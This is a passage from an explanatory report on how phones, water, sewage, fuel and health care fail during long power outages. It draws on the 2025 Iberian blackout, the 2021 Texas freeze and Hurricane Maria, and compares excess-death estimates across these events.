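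Portugal's emergency radio network, SIRESP, which police and firefighters use, struggled. It has 550 base stations with batteries and about two dozen mobile generators, enough for roughly one station in 23. That covers a local power cut but is far too few for a national one. Three days after the blackout, the government ordered a study for the network's urgent replacement. Spain's emergency radio may have done better, but the evidence is thin. A personal blog, oleguer.cat's *Power outage*, reports that it had generators contracted for up to five days.

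Satellite links worked for anyone who could power a dish. Starlink, a satellite internet service, lost its Madrid ground site about five and a half hours after the collapse, but Madory found that it rerouted Spanish customers through London and Milan without interruption. Portuguese air traffic control continued its service throughout, according to the aviation regulator's findings reported in The Portugal News.

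### Why repair work needs phones

Restoring the grid depends partly on communications. Red Eléctrica (2026) reports that its staff carried out more than 7,000 switching operations remotely, or about seven a minute if spread over the 16 hours it took to rebuild the transmission grid. Each one needed a working link between the control room and the equipment.

Transmission operators stayed in contact with each other and with regional coordination centres through direct calls, email and a European alert system, according to Power Peak Digest. But phone failures slowed the restart. They affected contact between control centres and the crews they had sent out, and in at least one case between Red Eléctrica's control centre and those of the local network companies, according to the Spanish government's committee. Staff eventually fixed the phone problems.

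Mobile coverage was at its worst between 21:00 and 22:00, when about half of Spain's electricity demand was still unmet and local companies had the most substations left to reconnect. Crews relying on ordinary mobile phones were therefore most likely to lose contact during the busiest part of the restart. Phones and the grid depend on each other, which hardly matters in a two-hour outage, when most of the batteries are still running, but the dependence gets stronger after about six hours.

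Fuel deliveries for generators need working phones too, and some generators need a person to visit them. Kehoe thinks these visits are one reason Movistar, which has many rural masts, took almost a day and a half to get the share of its customers without signal below 2%, nearly twice as long as its Spanish rivals.

Service did not return everywhere as soon as the power did. Vodafone Spain had recovered 99.5% of its mobile coverage by noon on 29 April, but the Portuguese operator ONI did not declare its network normal until 15:00 on 30 April, two days after the collapse (*Service Information*, 2025).

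Physical damage can make outages last much longer, as it does for the grid. Storm Kristin destroyed telecoms equipment in Portugal in January 2026, and almost six months later about 1,600 fixed lines were still out of service, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026). These were under 1% of the lines the storm had cut.

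## How soon do water, sewage and fuel supplies fail?

Sewage pumps and filling stations stop as soon as the power fails. In many towns, tap water keeps running for about a day because gravity feeds it from a tank on a hill or tower. Waterworks with generators last longer if diesel is delivered to them. The times below are for a blackout that damages nothing else.

| Service | How long it lasts without the grid | Basis |
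|---|---|---|
| Upper floors of a tall building | Minutes, unless the roof has a tank | Engineering reasoning |
| Filling station without a generator | Stops at once | Engineering reasoning |
| Sewage pumping station without a generator | Under an hour to several hours before it overflows | Engineering estimate |
| Taps in a gravity-fed town | About a day | Rule of thumb for storage |
| Site with a diesel generator | Often one to three days on one tank | Planning assumption |

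None of these times was measured. The measurements come from disasters, mainly the Texas freeze of February 2021, in which cold and flooding also caused damage.

### From the river to the tap

A typical waterworks uses electricity at every stage. Pumps lift water from a river, lake or well. The treatment plant needs power to dose chemicals, push water through filters and disinfect it. Bigger pumps then force the clean water into the mains and up into storage tanks. When the power fails, all of this stops and the town has only the water left in the tanks.

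A raised tank supplies water by gravity. Each metre of height adds about 1.4 pounds per square inch (psi) of pressure, so a tank whose water surface is 40 metres above a street supplies that street at about 57 psi with no pump running. Pressure depends on the height of the water, not the amount left. If the water in that tank is 5 metres deep, the pressure falls by only an eighth as the tank empties, so customers notice very little until it is nearly dry, and then they lose their water quickly.

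A tank holding 2.5 million litres would supply a town of 10,000 people for 30 hours if each person used 200 litres a day. If burst pipes and people filling their baths doubled the demand, the water would last 15 hours.

Street pressure can't lift water to the top of a tall building. *Resilience Analysis of Potable Water Service after Power Outages* (Klise, Moglen and colleagues, 2022) models the water systems of the US Virgin Islands and gives an average pressure of 55.6 psi on the island of St Croix. If a tap needs 20 psi to work properly, the remaining 35 psi can lift water about 25 metres, or roughly eight floors. A taller building needs its own booster pumps. When they stop, the upper floors lose water within minutes, while the utility's gauges in the street still show normal pressure.

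### Why lost pressure leads to boil notices

Water pipes leak outwards as long as the pressure is high. Klise and colleagues put the loss at about 14% of supply on St Thomas and as much as 40% on St Croix. When the pressure drops, the flow through the same cracks can reverse and carry in contamination from the surrounding soil and groundwater (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2016). The emergency minimum pressure in Texas is 20 psi (Tiedmann, Spearing and colleagues, 2023, *Tracking the Post-Disaster Evolution of Water Infrastructure Resilience*). When pressure falls below a minimum like this, a utility tells its customers to boil water before drinking it.

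A blackout makes a boil-water notice hard to follow. Households with electric cookers can't boil water, and many people won't hear about the notice if their phones and televisions are dead.

Boil notices also last longer than the loss of pressure, because the utility has to refill the pipes, flush them and send samples to a laboratory, where a standard bacteria test takes about a day. Even a brief drop in pressure can therefore leave a town without safe tap water for a couple of days.

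### Why sewage overflows early

Sewage flows downhill through pipes to a low point, where a pumping station lifts it so it can flow on to the treatment works. The station's pit holds very little. If the pit and the pipes leading to it have room for another 60,000 litres, and the 10,000 people uphill send down 20 litres a second, the pit overflows 50 minutes after the pumps stop. At night, with a third of the flow, it takes two and a half hours.

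Sewage operators can't shut off the inflow. A water tower that keeps taps running for a day also lets people keep flushing, which makes the sewage problem worse. The EPA warns that without pumps, raw sewage may run into rivers or back up into homes and businesses. Lee County, Florida, asks residents to save water after a hurricane for this reason, and warns that a nearby sewage station may still be without power after their homes have it back. *A Resilience Evaluation Framework for Electric Distribution Systems*, a 2026 simulation study, also models pump failures causing sewage floods.

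The utilities that Tiedmann and colleagues interviewed reported only limited damage to their sewage systems during the Texas freeze, probably in part because homes without running water produce little sewage. A blackout in mild weather could do more damage, because full water towers and intact pipes would keep water running to homes.

### Full tanks and no fuel

A filling station stores petrol and diesel in buried tanks and uses an electric pump to lift the fuel to the nozzle. Without power, it cannot sell fuel even if it has thousands of litres left. The depots where road tankers load also need electricity for their pumps, fire protection, vapour controls and billing computers. A depot with a generator can keep loading tankers, but if its fuel arrives by pipeline, the pipeline's pumps need power too.

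Demand for diesel jumps at about the same time. Backup generators burn almost no diesel in a normal month, so fuel companies keep only enough lorries for their everyday customers. In a wide blackout, waterworks, phone companies, data centres, care homes and hospitals all start their generators within the same minute and need to refill them within the same day or two.

Fuel deliveries can fall far short of demand when many generators run at once. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 generators that each run for 20 hours on a full tank, keeping them all running would take 1,200 deliveries a day. If local suppliers have 20 small tankers that can each make 12 stops a day, they can make only 240 deliveries, enough for 200 generators. Real generators have different tank sizes and loads, so their refills would be more spread out. But a supply contract that looks sound for one site may be of little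 use if the same supplier has signed contracts with fifty others.

Public relief efforts can't easily replace lost supplies. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found in case studies of the 2017 hurricanes that larger and more isolated populations depend more on private companies to deliver fuel, water and food in time.

Water utilities in Texas ran low on diesel for their generators during the freeze, and in some tanks the diesel gelled in the cold, according to Tiedmann and colleagues. Other generators simply failed. Afterwards, several utilities enlarged their fuel tanks and bought additives to stop the gelling.

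### The Texas freeze: gas and electricity

In February 2021, an arctic front brought temperatures of about −14 °C to Austin and −12 °C to Houston, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Electricity demand reached a winter record on the evening of 14 February, just as power plants were freezing and running short of gas.

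The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can import only a little over 1,000 MW from its neighbours. At 01:20 on 15 February it ordered the first deliberate power cuts, totalling 1,000 MW, but plants kept failing and the grid's frequency kept falling. If the frequency had stayed below a set level for nine minutes, plants producing about 17,000 MW would have disconnected automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Operators raised it back above that level after just over four minutes. By 19:00 they had cut off 20,000 MW of demand. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, equal to nearly half of the record winter demand.

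The operators meant to rotate these cuts so that each district lost power only briefly, but many customers who lost power on the first night stayed without it. The operators had to reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding and spare hospitals and other critical users. With up to 28% of demand off at once, they had few circuits left to swap in. The ordered cuts lasted about 70 hours, until 23:55 on 17 February. The neighbouring grids to the north and east, which could import power, needed only a few hours of cuts.

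Gas and electricity failed together because each industry depends on the other. Most gas-fired plants store little fuel, so they need a steady flow from the pipeline. Wells, gathering lines and the plants that clean the gas need electricity. When operators cut power to a gas field to protect the grid, they reduce the fuel reaching power plants, which can force further power cuts.

Grid companies keep lists of critical users to protect from load shedding, but most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on those lists. ERCOT had not foreseen that the power cuts would disrupt the gas supply.

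The loop made the crisis worse but didn't start it. At its lowest, gas production in Texas was 70% below its January average. Across the affected states, freezing and bad weather caused 58% of the fall in output. Some wells froze, operators shut others to protect them, and icy roads kept lorries from collecting the waste water that comes up with the gas. Loss of power caused a little over a fifth of the fall (FERC and NERC give both 21.5% and 23.5%), including losses from lines brought down by ice as well as deliberate cuts.

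The timing supports the same conclusion. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had already failed or cut their output by 14 February, before any load shedding. Gas shortages caused about 27% of all generator failures in the region, while frozen equipment caused 44%. If power loss caused 23.5% of the gas shortage, multiplying that by the 27% suggests that the loop accounts for about 6% of generator failures. This estimate is rough because contracts mattered too. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that had outages had firm contracts for both the gas and the pipeline space to carry it.

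Operators had packed extra gas into the pipelines before the storm, so a fall in output at the wells took time to reach the power plants. If a longer cold spell used up that gas, the loop between gas and power supplies might do more harm than it did in three days.

When the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

### The Texas freeze: water

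The water failures peaked as the power was coming back. The power times in the table come from FERC and NERC. The water figures for 18 and 19 February come from *After-Action Review of Public Water Systems and Winter Storm Uri* (2021) by TCEQ, the state's water regulator. The later water figures come from The Texas Tribune's *Texans confront outages, food and water needs as feds issue disaster declaration* (2021), KVIA's *About 390,000 Texans still under boil water advisories from storm*, Sierra Club's *After the Storm* (2021) and WaterISAC (2021), a security network for water utilities.

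| Date | Power | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Cuts begin at 01:20 and reach 20,000 MW by 19:00 | Systems begin to lose pressure |
| 17 February | Last ordered cuts end at 23:55 | |
| 18 February | Some customers still off because of ice damage | 16.4 million people under boil notices, the peak |
| 19 February | ERCOT returns to normal operation at 10:35 | 1,985 water systems under notice, the peak |
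| 20 February | | 14.4 million people affected, over 150,000 of them with no working supply |
| 23 February | | 8.7 million people |
| 1 March | | About 390,000 people |
| 8 March | | 38 systems |

Almost 18 million people came under a boil notice during the week, according to *Recommendations to Improve Public Water System Resiliency*, a memo by the regulator's La Caille (2022). Five days after the peak, about half of those affected still couldn't drink their tap water. On 20 February the head of the agency, Toby Baker, told reporters that his house was on its fourth day without water.

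Comparing these figures with the 4.5 million people who lost power according to the FERC and NERC report, as is common, exaggerates the gap. *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans*, by Stipes, gives the same 4.5 million as homes and businesses, which would mean roughly 10 million people without power at the worst moment, and many others lost power at other times. In the University of Houston survey that Stipes describes, 69% of adults on the Texas grid lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours, and 49% lost running water, for an average of more than two days. In Harris County, which contains most of Houston, the University of Houston (2021) found that 91% lost power, for an average of 49 hours, and 65% lost running water, for an average of 56 hours.

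More people lost power than lost running water, and the water stayed off slightly longer. Boil notices caused more person-days of disruption than either. The survey area holds 91.5% of Texans, according to the University of Houston's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*, or about 26.5 million people. If children fared like the adults surveyed, people there spent about 32 million person-days without power and at least 26 million without running water. Interpolating between the dated figures in the table gives more than 90 million person-days under boil notices. But a household under a boil notice can still wash and flush the toilet, so a day under one is much easier to bear than a day in a freezing house.

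### How much of the water failure was due to the blackout?

The cold that cut the power also burst pipes, so it is hard to say how much of the water failure the blackout caused. Tiedmann and colleagues interviewed staff at 20 large utilities about a year later, and their findings suggest that power loss and burst pipes both contributed. Of those utilities, 85% lost power at a treatment works or pumping station. Many had some backup power, but few could run their whole system on it. Some treatment buildings lost their heating, froze, and needed repairs before they could restart.

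Demand also rose sharply at 85% of the utilities. Pipes burst in unheated homes, and the water often ran for days because the owners had left to find somewhere warm. Officials had advised people to leave taps dripping to stop pipes freezing, then asked them to save water. A false rumour that utilities were about to shut off the supply led people to fill containers. The extra demand drained the tanks while the pumps were struggling. Of the utilities, 55% issued boil notices and 45% had outages. Staff at three utilities described fires in areas with little or no water pressure to fight them.

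One utility kept its pumps running on backup power and still had interruptions, because so much water was escaping through customers' broken plumbing. State rules on emergency power didn't prevent the failures either. According to TCEQ, 55% of the 1,985 systems that issued notices were subject to rules requiring emergency power or preparedness plans. About 78% of those 1,985 systems served fewer than 3,300 people, and utilities that small have less money and fewer staff than the ones interviewed.

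In June 2021 the state passed a law ordering officials to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that feed power plants, and to decide which of them count as critical. The law also required water utilities to plan for emergency power. La Caille's memo recommended stricter generator maintenance and training for operators, and listed longer fuel storage as an option. Progress depended on equipment supply, and one utility manager expected to wait about two years for a portable generator. Several managers said the power company had cut off water facilities that were already marked as critical before the storm, so the designation may not be enough to keep a facility's power on.

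### When the pipes survive

The US Virgin Islands show more clearly what a power failure does on its own. Hurricanes Irma and Maria both hit the territory within two weeks in September 2017. Klise and colleagues report that the water systems survived largely intact, but the blackout stopped the pumping stations and the whole territory lost water for weeks. After Hurricane Harvey hit Texas the same year, 915,000 people there were without water for about seven days on average, according to CNA's *Supply Chain Resilience and the 2017 Hurricane Season* (2018), but flooding caused part of that.

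Klise and colleagues then simulated a four-week power cut on the islands, assuming no generators, undamaged pipes, nearly full tanks and normal water use. These systems store far more water than most towns do. Their storage equals 19 days of average production on St Thomas and St John, which share a system, and 8 days on St Croix.

| Simulated result | St Thomas and St John | St Croix |
|---|---|---|
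| Service falls below half of demand | 12 days | 8.8 days |
| No water at all | 23 to 26 days | 15 to 18 days |
| Taps working again after power returns | 1.1 days | 3 days |
| Tanks back to normal | More than 28 days | 6.7 days |

The water lasts longer than simple division suggests because people use less as the pressure falls. Real outages would probably start sooner than in the model, because a hurricane can arrive when the tanks are half empty and the model doesn't include storm damage to the pipes.

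In the simulation by Klise and colleagues, water systems without generators dropped below half of normal service in 9 to 12 days and ran dry in about two to four weeks. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* by Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues (2025) misreports this study as showing that hurricane blackouts cut a water network's resilience by nearly half. Half of normal demand was a warning threshold that Klise and colleagues chose, and in their full blackout scenarios service fell past it to zero. The review also gives an increase in recovery time from 6.7 days to more than 28, but those are the times for two different island systems, not for one system before and after a blackout.

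Nazari and colleagues also cite a study of recoveries after hurricanes in which the return of power accounted for 89% of the return of water service. This fits the experience of the Virgin Islands, where intact pumps had no electricity. But crews repair power lines, clear roads and fix water mains during the same weeks, so some of that 89% may reflect shared timing rather than water systems' dependence on power.

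Refilling the tanks takes much longer than getting the taps running. In the simulation, the largest tanks on St Thomas would need about 100 days to refill. If the power failed again during those months, the islands would start with much less than 19 days of water.

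## How soon does health care suffer, and how many people die?

People whose medical equipment runs on mains electricity are at risk within minutes or hours of a power cut. Ambulances slow down and pharmacies close on the first day. Hospitals can run on generators for days if the generators work and diesel keeps arriving. Deaths are harder to time, because most look like ordinary deaths from heart or lung disease and show up only as a rise in the daily total. The best estimates are about 90 extra deaths in New York in 2003, about 150 in Spain in 2025, and about 3,000 in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, some of which the storm itself caused.

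| Person or service | Lasts without the grid | Then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard home oxygen concentrator | Stops at once | An oxygen cylinder |
| Portable oxygen concentrator | 2 to 8 hours | A place to recharge |
| Home ventilator | Usually a few hours on its battery | A generator or a hospital |
| Clinic or pharmacy without a generator | Most services stop at once | Power, phones and refrigeration |
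| Dialysis patient | Two or three days between sessions | A clinic with power and clean water |
| Hospital with a working generator | Often one to several days on stored fuel | Diesel, water and staff |

The oxygen figures come from *Blackout in Spain*, a study of how the country's ambulance services coped in April 2025. The other figures are typical values, and individual patients and buildings vary a lot.

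### Home oxygen, ventilators and dialysis

An oxygen concentrator extracts oxygen from room air, and most home models have no battery. Patients usually also have an oxygen cylinder, but its size varies and some have none. During the Iberian blackout, many of these patients travelled on their own or by ambulance to hospitals or health centres with backup power. At least one person died when a home ventilator failed.

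Most patients whose home medical devices lose power need electricity more than they need a doctor. *Keeping the power on to home medical devices* describes hospitals in Louisiana treating "electricity emergencies" after Hurricane Isaac in 2012, while libraries and charity shelters took in some of the people who only needed to plug in a device. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, reports that emergency calls for breathing and heart problems rose in New York, and that more people went to one large hospital because their breathing equipment had stopped.

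Dialysis patients have more time, but their treatment needs both power and water. A session takes several hours and typically uses more than 100 litres of purified water, and most patients need three sessions a week. A one-day outage means rescheduling sessions, but after three or four days without treatment, fluid and potassium can build up to dangerous levels. Portuguese dialysis clinics rely on the public water supply, and *When the lights went out* reports that the blackout affected clinics in areas where electric pumps deliver the water. When Superstorm Sandy hit New York in 2012, one emergency department had 27 people waiting for dialysis at once, according to the review *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health*.

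### Ambulances and medicines

No ambulance service in Spain had a plan for a blackout. Crews drove through junctions where the traffic lights were out, and most filling stations could not sell them fuel. Some staff did not know how to use the older radios they had to use instead, and managers had trouble reaching off-duty colleagues by phone. The services suspended non-urgent transport. Ambulances parked at hospitals could plug into the hospitals' generators.

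In the northern region of Asturias, the number of emergency calls fell slightly, but people without a phone signal could not call, so the drop may not mean that fewer people needed help. *Knowledge gained from a 31-h power outage in Berlin Köpenick* reports that the 31-hour outage in that district led to 112 fire service call-outs, compared with about 2,660 call-outs of all kinds over the two days.

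Closed pharmacies do little harm on the first day, because most people have some tablets at home and insulin usually keeps for about four weeks at room temperature. The harm grows as those supplies run out. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) asked households what had gone wrong with their medical care. The most common problem was being unable to get medicines (14.4%), followed by trouble powering breathing equipment (9.5%) and closed medical facilities (8.6%).

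### Hospitals on generator power

Fire-safety codes require American hospitals to get backup power to vital circuits within 10 seconds. Staff must run the generators for 30 minutes every month and for four hours once every three years. German rules allow 15 seconds and call for 24 hours of backup supply. The main American accreditation body expects hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but it doesn't require 96 hours of fuel, and the plan can be to evacuate.

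A four-hour test every three years is weak evidence that a generator will run for four days. In Köpenick, the local hospital's backup power failed and crews moved its intensive-care patients elsewhere. During Sandy, floodwater knocked out backup power at NYU Langone Medical Center in New York, and staff evacuated about 300 patients, carrying many down the stairs. At nearby Bellevue Hospital, the generators were on the 13th floor, but their fuel pumps were in the flooded basement. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up by hand, but the hospital still had to evacuate. Flooding caused both Manhattan failures, so they show more about how storms disable backup power than about how long generators last in a blackout without flooding.

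Hospitals can make their fuel last longer by using less power. Most Portuguese hospitals postponed planned operations, outpatient appointments and routine tests for this reason. Cutting fuel use by a quarter would make a 48-hour supply last 64 hours. But a hospital can't cut much for long, because patients arrive from homes and clinics that have no backup power. It also has to compete for fuel deliveries with everyone else in the region who runs a generator.

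Care homes often have less protection than hospitals. In September 2017 Hurricane Irma knocked out the air conditioning at a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida, for about three days, and 12 residents died. Florida then required nursing homes to have backup power that can keep residents' rooms at or below 81 °F (27 °C) for 96 hours.

### How researchers estimate excess deaths

Excess deaths are the number of people who died minus the number expected to die in the same place and season. Researchers estimate the expected number by fitting a model to earlier years, allowing for trends, the time of year and usually the weather, and projecting it over the days of the disaster. They can use this method without knowing why each person died, but it doesn't show the causes.

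Small effects are also hard to detect in national death totals. Spain expects about 1,160 deaths a day in late April, or 3,480 over three days. Chance alone can move that three-day total by about 118 either way, which is twice the square root of 3,480, the usual rule for counts of independent events. Weather, infections and errors in the model widen the range to about 180 either way. A blackout that killed 50 people across Spain could therefore not be detected in the national total.

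The ranges in brackets below are 95% intervals, meaning the values reasonably compatible with the data.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Two teams have estimated the deaths from the Iberian blackout. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) covered Spain and Portugal in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. They trained three Bayesian models on deaths from 2010 to 2024 in 22 regions, adjusted for temperature, holidays and Covid-19, and kept the model that best reproduced normal daily deaths.

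| Excess deaths in Spain | García-García and colleagues | Konstantinoudis and Riou |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April only | −20 (−80 to 40) | 14 (−59 to 80) |
| 28 to 30 April | 147 (−35 to 330) | 167 (28 to 300) |
| 28 April to 4 May | Not estimated | 72 (−202 to 319) |
| Women, 28 to 30 April | 125 (−3 to 254) | 139 (39 to 228) |
| Ages 65 to 84, 28 to 30 April | 94 (63 to 125) | 50 (−38 to 140) |
| Ages 85 and over, 28 to 30 April | 32 (5 to 59) | 99 (6 to 190) |

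Both teams found no clear rise in deaths on the day of the blackout and a rise of about 5% over the three days. Konstantinoudis and Riou give 2.4%, but their 167 excess deaths are 4.8% of the 3,480 deaths expected in Spain over that period. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both teams counted largely the same deaths.

The first study's total could be due to chance. Of the 162 spring days that García-García and colleagues compared, 28 April 2025 had only the twelfth-highest three-day excess in deaths. The daily excess was clearer on 29 April (84) and 30 April (83).

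The studies disagree about age. García-García and colleagues found the strongest effect at 65 to 84, but their interval for that group is only 31 deaths either way, when chance alone would make it about 72. The interval probably reflects uncertainty about the model's average but not the random variation in deaths around it. Konstantinoudis and Riou give more believable intervals, and they found most of the excess among women aged 85 and over (98 deaths, with a range of 21 to 167). More women than men live to that age, and many of them rely on care homes or visiting nurses.

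In Portugal, Konstantinoudis and Riou found 6 excess deaths over three days (−65 to 73), which is no detectable effect. On the day of the blackout, they found 28 fewer deaths than expected among people over 84, with an interval that excludes zero. It is hard to see how a blackout could save the lives of very old people, so this is probably noise, and the results for other small groups could also be noise. Their table has 72 estimates, and we would expect three or four to stand out by chance.

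The estimate of excess deaths in Spain is smaller when it covers the whole week. This may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, which epidemiologists call mortality displacement or "harvesting", or because the later days add noise. Neither team had records of when each neighbourhood got its power back, so they couldn't check whether longer outages led to more deaths.

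### New York, August 2003

The effect was much easier to see in New York. The power failed at about 16:10 on 14 August 2003, when temperatures were above 90 °F (32 °C). Some neighbourhoods had power again by early the next morning, and the whole city did by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Anderson and Bell (2012) modelled the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. During the blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122% (28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%), for about 90 excess deaths in total. Most of the excess deaths were from disease, because accidents normally cause a small share of deaths.

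*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists the explanations Anderson and Bell considered: people climbing stairs because lifts had stopped, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies, air pollution and heat. Taller buildings also lost their water supply. People aged 65 to 74 were the worst affected, a younger group than in Spain. People in their late sixties may be more likely to live alone on an upper floor and attempt the stairs, but the study couldn't test that.

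Displacement doesn't explain the New York deaths well. It would have pushed the risk of dying below normal for the rest of the month, but the risk stayed slightly above normal.

### Hurricane Maria: 64, 2,975 or 4,645?

Puerto Rico's government at first put the death toll of Hurricane Maria at 64. Two university teams then published much higher figures, which news reports often treated as competing estimates.

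Kishore and colleagues' Harvard-led team visited 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018 and asked who had died. Among the 9,522 people in the sample, 38 had died between the hurricane on 20 September and the end of 2017, compared with about 23 expected at the previous year's death rate. Each of the roughly 15 extra deaths represents about 320 across the island, which gives the estimate of 4,645 extra deaths. Chance alone could easily move the count of 38 by 12 in either direction, so the interval runs from 793 to 8,498.

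Kishore and colleagues used a survey to estimate deaths after Hurricane Maria because the government had stopped releasing death records. The Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) describes their figure of 4,645 as the middle of a range. If anything, they thought it was too low, since nobody is left to report the death of a person who lived alone. Adjusting for that raised the estimate to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889).

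George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* did use the death records. It found 16,608 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, against 13,633 expected, an excess of 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290). That period is two months longer than the survey's. For September to December the excess was 2,098, well inside the survey's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The George Washington estimate is better because it is based on every registered death instead of being extrapolated from 38 deaths.

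The study's interval is too narrow, though, because it leaves out uncertainty about how many people were still on the island. The population fell by about 8% between mid-September and mid-February as people left. With fewer people, a model expects fewer deaths, so more of the actual deaths count as excess. If the hurricane had caused no extra migration, the excess would be only 1,191 (836 to 1,544), according to the journal version of the study, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018).

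That scenario is clearly wrong, since people did leave. But the adjustment for migration may be too large. It lowers expected deaths by about 12%, more than the fall in population, even though Kishore and colleagues found that those who left were mostly young, with a median age of 25. However, *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of the competing estimates that settled on 3,000 to 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018 after accounting for migration. About 3,000 is a reasonable figure to use, but the uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

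### How many of Maria's deaths came from lost power?

Nobody has measured this. Households in the survey went an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage between the hurricane and the end of the year. The hurricane also blocked roads and destroyed homes.

Families told Kishore and colleagues that about a third of the 38 deaths, or around 13, followed delayed or missing medical care. That is nearly as many as the 15 or so deaths above normal. If interrupted care caused all of these deaths, it would explain most of the excess, but families can't know who would have survived with normal care. Care also stopped for several reasons, many of which resulted from lost power, including closed clinics, dead phones and dry taps.

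The causes of death after Hurricane Maria give some support to the view that people died because they lost power and care. In *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*, Lugo and Rivera (2023) found significant excess deaths from heart disease, diabetes, kidney failure, sepsis, pneumonia and influenza, and Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, but not from cancer, traffic accidents or falls. There were about eight excess diabetes deaths a day in the last days of September and about two a day in October. Excess kidney deaths were slightly more frequent in October than in September. Lugo and Rivera suggest that dialysis centres lost power and had generators that weren't built for long use. The monthly numbers are small, but losing power and care would be expected to cause more deaths from diseases that need regular treatment.

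Remote districts waited much longer for electricity, but the survey found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate. It recorded only 38 deaths, so it could easily have missed a link. A George Washington University study found that excess mortality lasted longest in the poorest municipalities and among older men.

The most useful comparison comes from Florida, where some nursing homes lost power after Hurricane Irma and others in its path didn't. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that mortality among residents of the homes that lost power was about 25% higher in the first week and about 10% higher over 30 days. Adjusting for differences between residents hardly changed the result, though the homes that lost power may also have had worse storm damage. Losing power therefore probably kills frail people, in addition to those killed by the storm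 itself.

### Duration, temperature and age

Person-days without power allow a rough comparison of the three blackouts, assuming that 45 million people lost power for an average of 10 hours in the Spanish blackout, 8 million for 20 hours in New York's, and 3.2 million for 84 days in Puerto Rico's.

| Blackout | Conditions | Person-days without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million person-days |
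|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 | Mild weather | 19 million | 167 | 9 |
| New York, August 2003 | Very hot | 7 million | 90 | 13 |
| Puerto Rico, to end of 2017 | Hurricane damage | 270 million | 2,098 | 8 |

The rates are surprisingly close, but they shouldn't be treated as a constant. The interval for Spain runs from 1.5 to 16, and adding Portugal would lower the rate to about 7. Puerto Rico's figure includes people killed by the storm and leaves out those who died in 2018. Its rate might have been higher without generators and aid from the mainland. Even at New York's rate, a year without power would kill about 0.5% of a population. That would be a catastrophe, but with far fewer deaths than in claims that most people would die. Those claims depend on a collapse of food and water supplies, which none of these places went through.

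Temperature probably explains part of New York's higher rate. Cold can also kill, and the Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 freeze, about two-thirds from exposure to cold. The evidence from milder or shorter events is mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite studies that found rises of 2% to 6% after smaller New York outages and 11% after a 2019 typhoon blackout in Tokyo. However, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, also about Tokyo, found little effect.

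Older people are at the highest risk everywhere, though their share of all deaths can mislead. People 65 or over made up about 77% of deaths in Puerto Rico in the months after Maria, but also 76% in the same months a year earlier, according to Cowan and colleagues. The increase over expected deaths is a better measure, and it was 33% for men over 65, compared with 22% for the whole population.

### Why official counts are lower

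Officials confirmed eight deaths from the Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Spanish media counted ten. Four of the eight confirmed deaths came from carbon monoxide or fires, after people used generators, candles or improvised heating and cooking. Deaths from generator fumes are much easier to link to a blackout than less direct ones. If an 88-year-old with heart failure dies two days later because a nurse couldn't come, no one may think to check for a link.

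Puerto Rico's rules for attributing deaths made this worse. According to George Washington University, officials could count only people the storm killed directly, such as by flooding, flying debris or collapsing buildings. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had guidance that also covered deaths from loss of medical care, but many doctors hadn't received it, and most had no formal training in filling in death certificates. Some were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgement was subjective and they feared legal trouble. The forensic institute also had to confirm each disaster death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending an examiner out on damaged roads.

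Blackouts can disrupt the counting of deaths. Spain's death-monitoring system stopped receiving notifications for several days after the blackout of 28 April 2025, and in Puerto Rico the average delay in registering a death rose from 12 days to 17 after Hurricane Maria. An official count from the first week is therefore best read as a minimum. Statistical estimates can be too high or too low, and they need weeks of complete records. Puerto Rico's governor adopted 2,975 as the official toll in August 2018, eleven months after the storm.

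## How do models turn these dependencies into a timeline, and how well do they match the record?

A planner can't predict when a town's services will fail just from how long each battery and tank lasts, because a service may start using its backup only after another service fails. Researchers work out the order of events in four main ways: they ask experts to write a scenario, add up how long the backups last along each chain of services, adapt equations from economics, or simulate failures spreading through a network. Adding up the backup times is the simplest method and comes closest to the times recorded in real blackouts.

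### Expert scenarios

In 2011 the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) published a study of what a long blackout would do to Germany. EBP, a consultancy that worked on the study, describes the scenario in *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures* as an outage of about six weeks affecting several states. *Blackout* (Riehm, 2015) lists telecommunications, transport, water and sewage, food, health care and finance among the sectors covered. EBP also looked at prisons.

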